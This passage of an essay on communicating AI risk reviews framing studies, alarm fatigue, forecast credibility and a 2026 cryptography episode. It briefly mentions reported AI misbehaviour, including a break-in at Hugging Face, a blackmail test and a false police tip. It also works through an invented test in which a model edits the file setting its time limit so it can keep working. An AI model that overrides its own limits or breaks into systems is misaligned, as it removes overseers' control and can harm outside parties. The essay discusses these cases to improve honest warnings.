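| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
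| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| How serious present harms would be (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely present harms are (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more capable of causing ordinary harm. Only the −0.42 result from May supported the distraction hypothesis, but it narrowly missed the stricter standard and did not reappear in a larger sample in June. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

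As Hoes fairly summarized it to the University of Zurich, talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary by a writer who takes extinction risk seriously, goes further and calls the distraction claim untrue. But many critics are complaining about what editors and ministers focus on. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased hiring software, and its readers can't worry about software they have never heard of. An experiment in which everyone reads whatever the researchers provide cannot detect this effect.

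The study's timing also makes it relevant to alarm fatigue. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending humanity fell between November 2023 and late 2024. Halfway through that period, five headlines still changed what people believed. This is consistent with the view that people worried less because they were hearing fewer warnings, and hard to reconcile with the view that warnings had stopped working.

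### What one warning changes

The earliest of these studies had no control group. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, ran ten surveys of 50 people each for the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of such risks. Participants read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end humanity. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos worked better than articles.

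The Observatory also asked people to list three events that might cause human extinction. More than 90% mentioned neither AI nor robots, although most had presumably seen a film in which robots try to wipe out humanity.

Hou and colleagues' main experiment found that using human-sounding words for AI made little difference. They also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had really shifted than if they hadn't. For confidence in testing, the equivalent figure was 37.

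The result on whether humans could lose control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising because the articles were about catastrophe. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading, which may have blurred any change. They also did this for safety testing, so the result of 37 there is less certain than it appears. If that result is right, frightening articles may reduce people's belief that safety tests work, which is a problem for campaigners who want to make them mandatory.

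People at the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already knew the arguments. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, answered a moderator's counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the moderator.

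The change was smaller than it sounds, because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people who completed both surveys gave the same answer twice.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
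| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. The groups had started from similar estimates, so the difference isn't explained by a ceiling effect, in which somebody who already says 90% has little room to go up.

Saturation is a more plausible explanation, though it need not involve weariness. People who have already weighed an argument have no reason to change their minds when they hear it again. Irritation with the message would have lowered the experts' estimates, but only two of the ten lowered theirs.

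Self-selection limits what the event can show about fatigue, because people tired of hearing about AI doom are unlikely to attend a lecture on it. Those who came had put the risk at about 50% before the talk, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The organisers also asked about familiarity only after the talk, so people whose minds it had just changed may have felt in hindsight that they had known little. Without a control group, we cannot tell how much of the pattern comes from this, or from newcomers being more willing to give the answer the speaker obviously wanted.

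The average increase at Harvard, 6.4 points, is close to the 6.8 points that Georgiadis measured three years earlier. If warnings had become much less effective in between, the Harvard increase might have been smaller. But an hour with an author is a much stronger intervention than a short video, and the two audiences had little in common, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### Which messages move people to act

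*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach and colleagues, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI risk would make them most likely to take action. It tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Participants saw each message about three times on average.

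Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality and mental health scored lower, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

Forcing people to choose stops them from calling everything important, but it yields only a ranking. Extinction could come last even if a message about it would lead 28 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about jobs would lead 30. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also lower a theme's ranking, as a sentence about an AI therapist that made its user doubt "what's even real anymore" did for mental health. The study also didn't require anyone to act on the messages. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

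The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wanted a strategy for building public pressure. They therefore had reason to want to find a frame that works, but little reason to want the extinction frame to fail, because they share the fear of extinction.

A British trial had a similar result for extinction but not for jobs. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports scores of 100 for environmental damage, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction.

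Those scores look relative, with the strongest harm set at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But that figure covers everyone, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's funding request, warned that messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it.

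The essay finds the same pattern in activism. About 300 people joined PauseAI's largest protest against extinction risk, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition that stopped a single data centre in Pennsylvania. The comparison exaggerates the difference in support, because signing a petition takes less effort than marching and the Pennsylvanians had a specific decision they could block.

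Neither study shows that warnings about extinction do badly because people are tired of them. A commenter on the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gave a different reason, saying they would not join a movement focused solely on extinction because the arguments for it are wrong. In the American test, people aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth of six, higher than most groups did, although they have probably heard more about AI online than older people have. The relative success of warnings about weapons of mass destruction also suggests that people will respond to a catastrophe when they can picture how it would happen.

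### A real incident

In the summer of 2026, Engagious, a research firm that tests political messages, made an unplanned comparison using dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about each sentence as they hear it. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women.

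In late July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August the firm replaced these warnings with a plain account of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Groups that had earlier dismissed the message as fearmongering now found the danger plausible, and many participants were horrified. Most had not known about the incident.

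This is the most direct evidence so far on premise 3, that people class real misalignment evidence with films and so give it less attention. Participants did compare the story to films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, and the script included an acknowledgement that it sounded like Hollywood, but they still took it seriously. The result also casts doubt on premise 1, at least for evidence rather than stories, since most of these people had never heard of the break-in weeks after "Skynet Day".

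But Engagious gives no figures, the groups were small, and there was no control group. The August script also replaced a claim that AI makes people stupid with one that it is dehumanising, which may have made listeners more receptive.

A larger experiment supports the idea that specific details matter. Tabi Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one of several AI harms, including deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that every story raised concern, but stories about an individual victim raised it more than stories built on statistics. One reader objected that scenarios of an AI takeover can backfire when they are too specific. Describing a documented incident avoids that problem because the details are not invented.

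### The frames compared

The studies measured different things, and a frame can do well on one and badly on another.

| Frame | Belief that the danger is real | Concern | Support for policy | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Rises (Hoes and Gilardi, Georgiadis, Harvard) | View of AI's effect on society darkens (Hou and colleagues) | No clear result | Lowest of the themes in both countries |
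| Present harms | Already higher than for extinction | Rises, most with an individual victim | Depends on whether AI is shown as good or bad for the environment | Highest: jobs and children in the US, environment in Britain |
| A specific incident | Rises in small groups (Engagious) | Many were horrified | High even without it | Not tested |
| Expert agreement | Company heads convinced liberals only | Not tested | Not tested | Weaker than describing the risk itself (Trippenbach and colleagues) |
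| Comparison with other regulated dangers | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | 70% agreed in 2023, with no other wording to compare | Not tested |

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Messages about AI's environmental benefits lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidies.

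In other studies, support for regulation seems to depend little on the frame. Engagious' July groups backed all six proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AI Policy Institute's June poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that a majority preferred binding oversight however the question framed the alternative, and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute's questions forced a choice between two approaches, which tends to produce clear majorities. Even so, campaigners may not need a better frame to win voters' agreement, though they probably need one to get voters to act.

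The last two rows have the fewest entries, although the 2023 extinction statement used both frames. Its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may have reduced support for it, because such a comparison encourages readers to argue about how AI ranks against other risks. The most common objection Rethink Priorities recorded was that other problems matter more, and the researchers cautioned that people may have been reacting to the statement's particular wording. Nobody seems to have tested the statement with and without the comparison.

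### How long the effect lasts

No published experiment appears to have tested repeated AI warnings or measured the effect of a single warning weeks later. Studies of persuasion on other subjects suggest that most of the effect would be gone by then.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with a chatbot, and between 36% and 42% of the change in their views remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a steeper drop, from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 at follow-up. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4. If Georgiadis's increase of 6.8 points faded at the rates measured for AI, roughly one to three points would remain.

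*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is closer to how people encounter messages in daily life. In a pilot with 4,423 people, a chatbot spent about nine days covertly arguing that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up. During that time, attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with those of people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. The difference was 0.10 three weeks after the persuasion stopped and 0.03 after nine weeks, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

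This kind of fading is forgetting rather than fatigue. People who have forgotten a warning need to hear it again, whereas people who are tired of it need a break. The two would look the same in a poll, because both would show concern falling after a burst of warnings, as it did after spring 2023.

To separate fatigue from forgetting, researchers could send people no warnings, one, four or eight over two months, then give everyone the same report of a real incident. If repetition tires people, those who received eight warnings should spend the least time on the report and learn the least from it. If people merely forget the warnings, that group should read the report as carefully as everyone else. Worry ratings alone would not be enough, because people who had just read eight warnings might already be near the top of the scale.

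### Whether the best-performing frame is honest

A campaigner who fears extinction might read these studies and start talking about data centres and their water use. She may collect more signatures, but the people who sign will misunderstand what worries her and perhaps what she wants. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* comes close to recommending this when it says, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones."

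Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the remedies overlap. People angry about chatbots that encouraged a teenager's suicide might demand safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against a catastrophe. They admit that this "spillover" is not automatic. A campaign about children could end with only an age limit for chatbots.

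Their reply defends the strategy's effectiveness more than its honesty. Campaigning on a real harm isn't deceptive if the campaigner sincerely wants to prevent it, even if they fear something else more. It becomes misleading when the campaigner doesn't care about the harm, or when supporters would drop the policy if they knew what it was for. The commenter who rejects the extinction arguments but worries about present harms could happily support independent audits, but might feel used on learning that a campaign about electricity bills was meant to slow the development of superintelligence.

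A campaigner can avoid much of the conflict by changing the order of her concerns without hiding any. The August script that Engagious tested began with jobs, data centres and children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and then said openly that AI might one day threaten humanity by itself. Conservatives had rejected the warning when company heads gave it without the other concerns, but they grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing the whole script.

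Some people would leave extinction out to spare the public distress. One reader of Georgiadis's results did not want to measure success by how many people have "a new nightmare to stress them out". A defender of the study answered that people have a right to know, and that many would be furious if somebody had deliberately hidden climate change from them in the 1990s.

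## Ways of warning that keep credibility over time

An AI company or government institute that will issue warnings for years has to consider how each warning will look later, as well as how well it persuades people in an experiment, because people judge each warning partly by the last one. Five practices may help: stating probabilities and dates, grading severity, explaining why a feared event didn't happen, naming an action to take, and admitting uncertainty and contrary evidence. Most of the evidence for these practices comes from snow forecasts, terror alerts and experiments on persuasion.

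### Probabilities and dates

When a warning gives a probability and a time span, people know in advance how often to expect nothing to happen. Giving a probability also seems to help when the warning is issued, since students in LeClerc and Joslyn's study followed advice more when they could see the chance of frost. But forecasters who publish probabilities have to change them as evidence comes in, and many forecasters fear that this looks incompetent. In October 2016, forecasters in Washington State warned on a Wednesday of historic winds that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they didn't tone down the warning at once. Saturday was only windy, and critics accused them of gross exaggeration.

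*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020), which tells this story, reports three experiments that tested whether the fear is justified. Students saw forecasts on Monday and Tuesday for Wednesday's snow, advised schools whether to close, and then learned how much snow had fallen. They rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale. Changing a forecast lowered trust somewhat, but getting it wrong lowered trust more. The table compares forecasters who changed their forecast and were right with forecasters who kept it and were wrong.

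| Experiment | Students | Trust if changed and right | Trust if unchanged and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

The differences are small, and the third could be due to chance, but the students never trusted the unchanged forecast more. They also seemed to understand what an update is for, because their own snowfall estimates depended far more on Tuesday's forecast than on Monday's.

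*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) describes a later experiment in which 398 students saw 130 pairs of forecasts based on a real snowstorm. This time, contrary to the researchers' prediction, students' trust was slightly higher when the forecasts had changed, perhaps because the change alerted them to uncertainty. Errors still reduced trust, but less among students who also saw the chance of heavy snow. The experiments gave conflicting results on whether changing a forecast harms trust, but errors were consistently worse for trust than changes.

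By this standard, the AI Futures Project was right to keep moving its published dates in 2026, even though newspapers treated the first move as a retreat. But the students in Burgeno and Joslyn's study learned the outcome almost immediately and had no reason to question the forecaster's motives. The study measured *calculative trust*, which depends on past performance, and not *relational trust*, which depends on the speaker's intentions. Someone who already suspects an AI company of hype may see every revision as more evidence of it. Numbers can also look more exact than they are, which was Ball's objection to the 10% estimate of September 2026. A speaker can answer that objection only by explaining where the number came from.

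Forecasters may also be tempted to give a dishonest number, or none. If people blame a forecaster for missing a disaster but not for a wasted precaution, she will want them to act even when the danger is slight, so she exaggerates. If they blame her for both, she may prefer words like "could", which fit any outcome. Bolton and Katok, who study such advice as a game between a forecaster and a listener, name both temptations in their title, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*

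An invented example shows that both can have the same result. Suppose the chance of a flood is 1% on 90 days out of 100 and 30% on the other ten. Protection costs 1 unit a day and prevents a loss of 20, so it is worth buying when the chance is above 5%.

| What the forecaster says | What an experienced listener does | Average cost over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| The true chance each day | Buys protection on the ten dangerous days | 10 + (90 × 0.01 × 20) = 28 |
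| "Serious danger" every day | Never buys it, because floods come on only 3.9% of days | 3.9 × 20 = 78 |
| "A flood is possible" every day | Never buys it, for the same reason | 78 |

In the last two rows, the words are the same on safe and dangerous days, so they don't help the listener tell the days apart. The listener in these cases isn't tired or irrational.

### Levels of severity

Grading warnings helps people see which ones most deserve attention, provided that officials use the bottom of the scale as well as the top. In March 2002, after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced a terror alert system with five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe. Over the next nine years, the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. Officials raised it to orange several times, often without saying where an attack might come or what people should do.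 A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that the public was at best indifferent to it and at worst had lost confidence in it.

The colour-coded warning levels probably stopped changing because officials feared blame. An official who lowers the level a week before an attack may lose her job, but nobody will thank her for correctly keeping it at green for a year.

In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent". Each alert would describe the threat, suggest what people could do and expire on a stated date. But the department set the threshold so high that by December 2015 it had issued none, and it then added a lower category, the bulletin. This history shows how hard it is to set alert levels, but it isn't evidence that people trusted the new system more.

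An AI scale could rank incidents by what happened instead of by how frightening they sound. Level 1 might be misbehaviour in an artificial test, level 2 the same behaviour in ordinary use, level 3 harm to somebody outside the company, and level 4 a system its operators can't stop. The blackmail test of 2025 would be level 1 and the Hugging Face break-in level 3. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to place, because it reached outsiders but did little harm. Companies have a reason to grade their own incidents too low, so somebody else should check. Even a good scale will fail if the top level becomes routine, as happened in hospitals where prescribers override alerts labelled "critical".

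### Explaining why nothing happened

If a warner doesn't explain why the disaster they warned of hasn't happened, people will find their own explanation, and the easiest one is that the warner made the danger up. In a briefing note for the UCL Warning Research Centre, Brenda Mackie writes that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was a false alarm. She compares a warning to fire insurance, which isn't a waste of money just because the house didn't burn down. The note presents no data of its own. The comparison is also only partly reassuring for AI, because insurers know from millions of houses how often fires occur, and nobody has such figures for AI catastrophes.

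An honest explanation of why a predicted event hasn't happened has to choose among at least four possibilities: the event was always unlikely, precautions prevented it, the forecast period isn't over, or the warning was wrong. A speaker who never admits that a warning was wrong will look evasive. Lifland and Kokotajlo did better than most when they graded their own predictions for 2025. Critics could easily quote the resulting number, but everyone else could use it to judge the next forecast.

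Corrections should also reach the people who heard the alarm. On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false alert about an incoming missile, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. Some people later had symptoms of traumatic stress. An AI company makes a similar mistake if it announces a frightening test result in a press release and later corrects it in the appendix of a technical report.

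### Naming an action

Fear appeals work better when they tell people they can do something effective about the threat, and recommending an action can also help a warning work on people who doubt it. As Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012, the National Weather Service asked people who thought the storm "over-hyped and exaggerated" to err on the side of caution. People could do this without believing the forecast, as long as they accepted that it might be right.

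After a warning about an AI model, a business that uses the model can restrict what the model has access to, and a legislator can support independent audits. Most other readers can do nothing useful about a single incident, and a good warning would include that fact. Those readers would then have more reason to take notice when a later warning did call for them to act.

Naming an action can also put people off. Someone who dislikes regulation may reject a warning because it ends by calling for a law, as the Daily Wire did when it called Coxon's message a "pitch". And if the recommended action turns out useless or expensive, people will blame the warner even if the danger was real.

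### Admitting what counts against the warning

Researchers call a message *two-sided* if it mentions arguments against its own conclusion. In 1949 the psychologists Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis played students one of two recordings, both arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. One recording gave only supporting arguments, while the other also discussed objections. At first the two were about equally persuasive. A week later, some of the students heard the opposite case. Almost all who had heard the one-sided recording then gave up its conclusion, but most who had heard the two-sided one kept it.

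This design is closer to real life than an experiment with a single message, because people who hear an AI warning will soon hear somebody dispute it. But people can also hold on to a belief that is wrong. A few months after the experiment, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than many American experts had expected.

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of about a hundred experiments found that messages that raised objections and answered them were more persuasive than one-sided messages, but outside advertising, those that left the objections unanswered were less persuasive. Suppose a researcher reports that a model lied in an artificial test. If customers have seen the same behaviour, she can answer the objection that the test was unrealistic. If they haven't, she should say so, even though she will probably persuade fewer people that day. A critic would have pointed it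 out anyway, and her next report will be easier to believe.

### A graded warning about encryption

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, produced with unreleased Claude models. One paper described a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for protecting data from future quantum computers. The experts who explained the results faced the same difficulty as anyone who warns about AI, because the danger was real but not immediate, though the results did not concern misalignment.

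The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, responded the same day. Three claims stand out in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026):

1. The attack doesn't break the current standards. Even against their weakest versions, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks that are already impractical.
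2. Researchers will probably improve the attack soon. Whether they can improve it enough to threaten the standards is an open question.
3. Organisations should keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

The third claim matters because a reader might reasonably infer the opposite. Someone who heard only that AI had found a weakness in the new encryption might stay with the old, which is less safe against quantum computers. CIRG also listed steps to take in the meantime: use the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems so one scheme can easily replace another. It also reported good news, including findings that strengthen the case for a less efficient kind of lattice system.

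The statement is weakest on probabilities. The panel gave no date for "near future" and no estimate of the chance that a better attack would threaten the standards. If nothing has changed by 2030, readers won't know whether to count the statement's second claim as wrong. The panel may have had no basis for a number, but it could have said when it would reassess the risk.

The press treated the story very differently before and after publication. Rumours had circulated for about two weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had said that AI companies were almost certainly sitting on "bombshells". The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026) opened by mentioning possible human extinction. The headline of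 *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) said that a German agency "warns" that RSA, an older and widely used kind of encryption, may have been cracked, but according to the article, the agency was only reviewing such claims.

Headlines became calmer after the papers came out, but most left out part of the message. The headline of Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) conveys only the first of the three claims, though the article covers all of them. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) doesn't indicate how serious the questions are. Otto's headline, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), came closer to the full message by adding "not a reason to worry". The best headline, from Chowdhary's *Anthropic's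 Lattice Findings* (2026), conveys the first and third claims in five words: "No Panic, But Migrate Now".

Some readers may have felt they had heard it all before. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and stated that the attack affected no systems in use. The Hacker News (2026) ran its coverage under the words "just cracked post quantum", although the article explained that the larger versions of HAWK were still impractical to attack. Using "cracked" for such a result leaves editors without a stronger word for a real break.

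Then, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American bodies issued a much vaguer warning. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but didn't say which systems were affected. These discoveries were separate from the published papers, but Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) linked the NSA's advice to the papers. Someone who read "not a threat" on Tuesday and an urgent government warning on Wednesday could easily have concluded that the cryptographers had been wrong.

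The security researcher Christopher Soghoian blames the panic that followed on the lack of solid information. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he describes experts trying to work out the hidden flaw from the list of algorithms the NSA wanted people to stop using. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people "do not ignore this", then softened his advice, telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its new standards and urged people to adopt them faster, but it didn't name the affected systems either.

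Officials may have good reason to keep a weakness secret, since naming it could help attackers find it. But if they don't name it, outsiders can't check the warning or judge how quickly to act. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush their upgrades and accidentally take important systems offline.

### One test result written three ways

Suppose a company tests an AI model on a data-cleaning job with a one-hour time limit. In 14 of 200 runs, the model edits the file that sets the limit and keeps working. The test computer is not connected to anything else, and no harm results. When the researchers add an instruction not to touch the limit, the model edits the file in 2 of 200 runs.

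A newspaper could report this as a rogue-AI story:

> Rogue AI rewrites its own kill switch to stay alive

The company's engineers might publish a bare technical notice:

> Model modified run-time configuration in 14/200 evaluation runs (2/200 with added instruction). Issue closed.

A graded warning could read:

> In a test, our model gave itself extra working time by changing a setting in 14 of 200 runs. The test computer had no outside connection, and nobody was harmed. Telling the model not to change the setting reduced this to 2 of 200 runs. We think it was trying to finish its task, not to avoid being switched off, but we aren't certain. We grade this level 1 of 4, which means misbehaviour in a test. We estimate a 20% chance that a customer will report the same behaviour within six months. We recommend that users who leave the model to work unattended keep time limits where it can't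 edit them. Other users don't need to do anything. We will publish an update on 1 June.

| Version | What it claims | What would refute it | How it reads if nothing follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | The model wants to live and can override its controls | The test record refutes "kill switch", but it's unclear what could refute "to stay alive" | As another false alarm |
| Bare notice | The model edited a file a certain number of times | A repeat of the test with very different counts | As accurate, if anyone remembers it |
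| Graded warning | The counts, a probable reason, and a 20% chance of a customer report | For the reason, a model that extends its time after finishing the job; for the 20%, a poor record over many forecasts | As the likeliest outcome, to which the company gave an 80% chance |

The bare "issue closed" notice could do the most damage to credibility if harm follows, even though it looks safe. If a customer later loses data because a model ran all night, the notice will look like an attempt to hide the problem.

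A series of warnings can show whether the company's 20% estimates are accurate, but six quiet months after a single warning can't. If the company gives a 20% chance in each of 20 unrelated cases, about four of the events should happen. If none do, the company has probably been exaggerating, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). If twelve do, it has been playing down the risks. Rogue-AI headlines can't be checked this way because none of them includes a number.

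The company can't stop a newspaper from turning its graded warning into a rogue-AI headline, but it can make this less likely by offering a short headline of its own, such as "AI model extended its own time limit in test; check your settings".

### When care costs attention

Careful wording might earn trust over a decade but fail to get attention right away. In the 63-country climate experiment, people were most willing to share a post after reading the gloomy message. Earlier wild rumours probably created much of the interest in CIRG's sober statement. If a disaster is close, an exaggerated warning could do more good than an accurate one that people skip.

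The encryption rumours show the limits of this argument. They were partly right, since AI companies had made important discoveries that they hadn't published. The rumours got people's attention, but a bank couldn't use them to decide which systems to replace or how quickly, and the useful advice came from the dull documents.

The more warnings a speaker expects to give, the more reason there is to protect future credibility. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6–12 months, as Paul Christiano did in November 2026, has less reason to protect it than someone who thinks in decades. But that person could be wrong about the timing and would then need people to listen again in 2028. If a short timeline justified exaggerating, it would do so in every year that seemed likely to be the last, and the speaker would lose credibility like the forecaster who announced serious danger every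 day.

Some emergencies leave no time to estimate probabilities. If a model has broken into another company's servers, its developer should call that company before drafting a graded statement. The call can be as short as "disconnect these machines now", which is blunt but doesn't exaggerate, and the explanation can follow an hour later.
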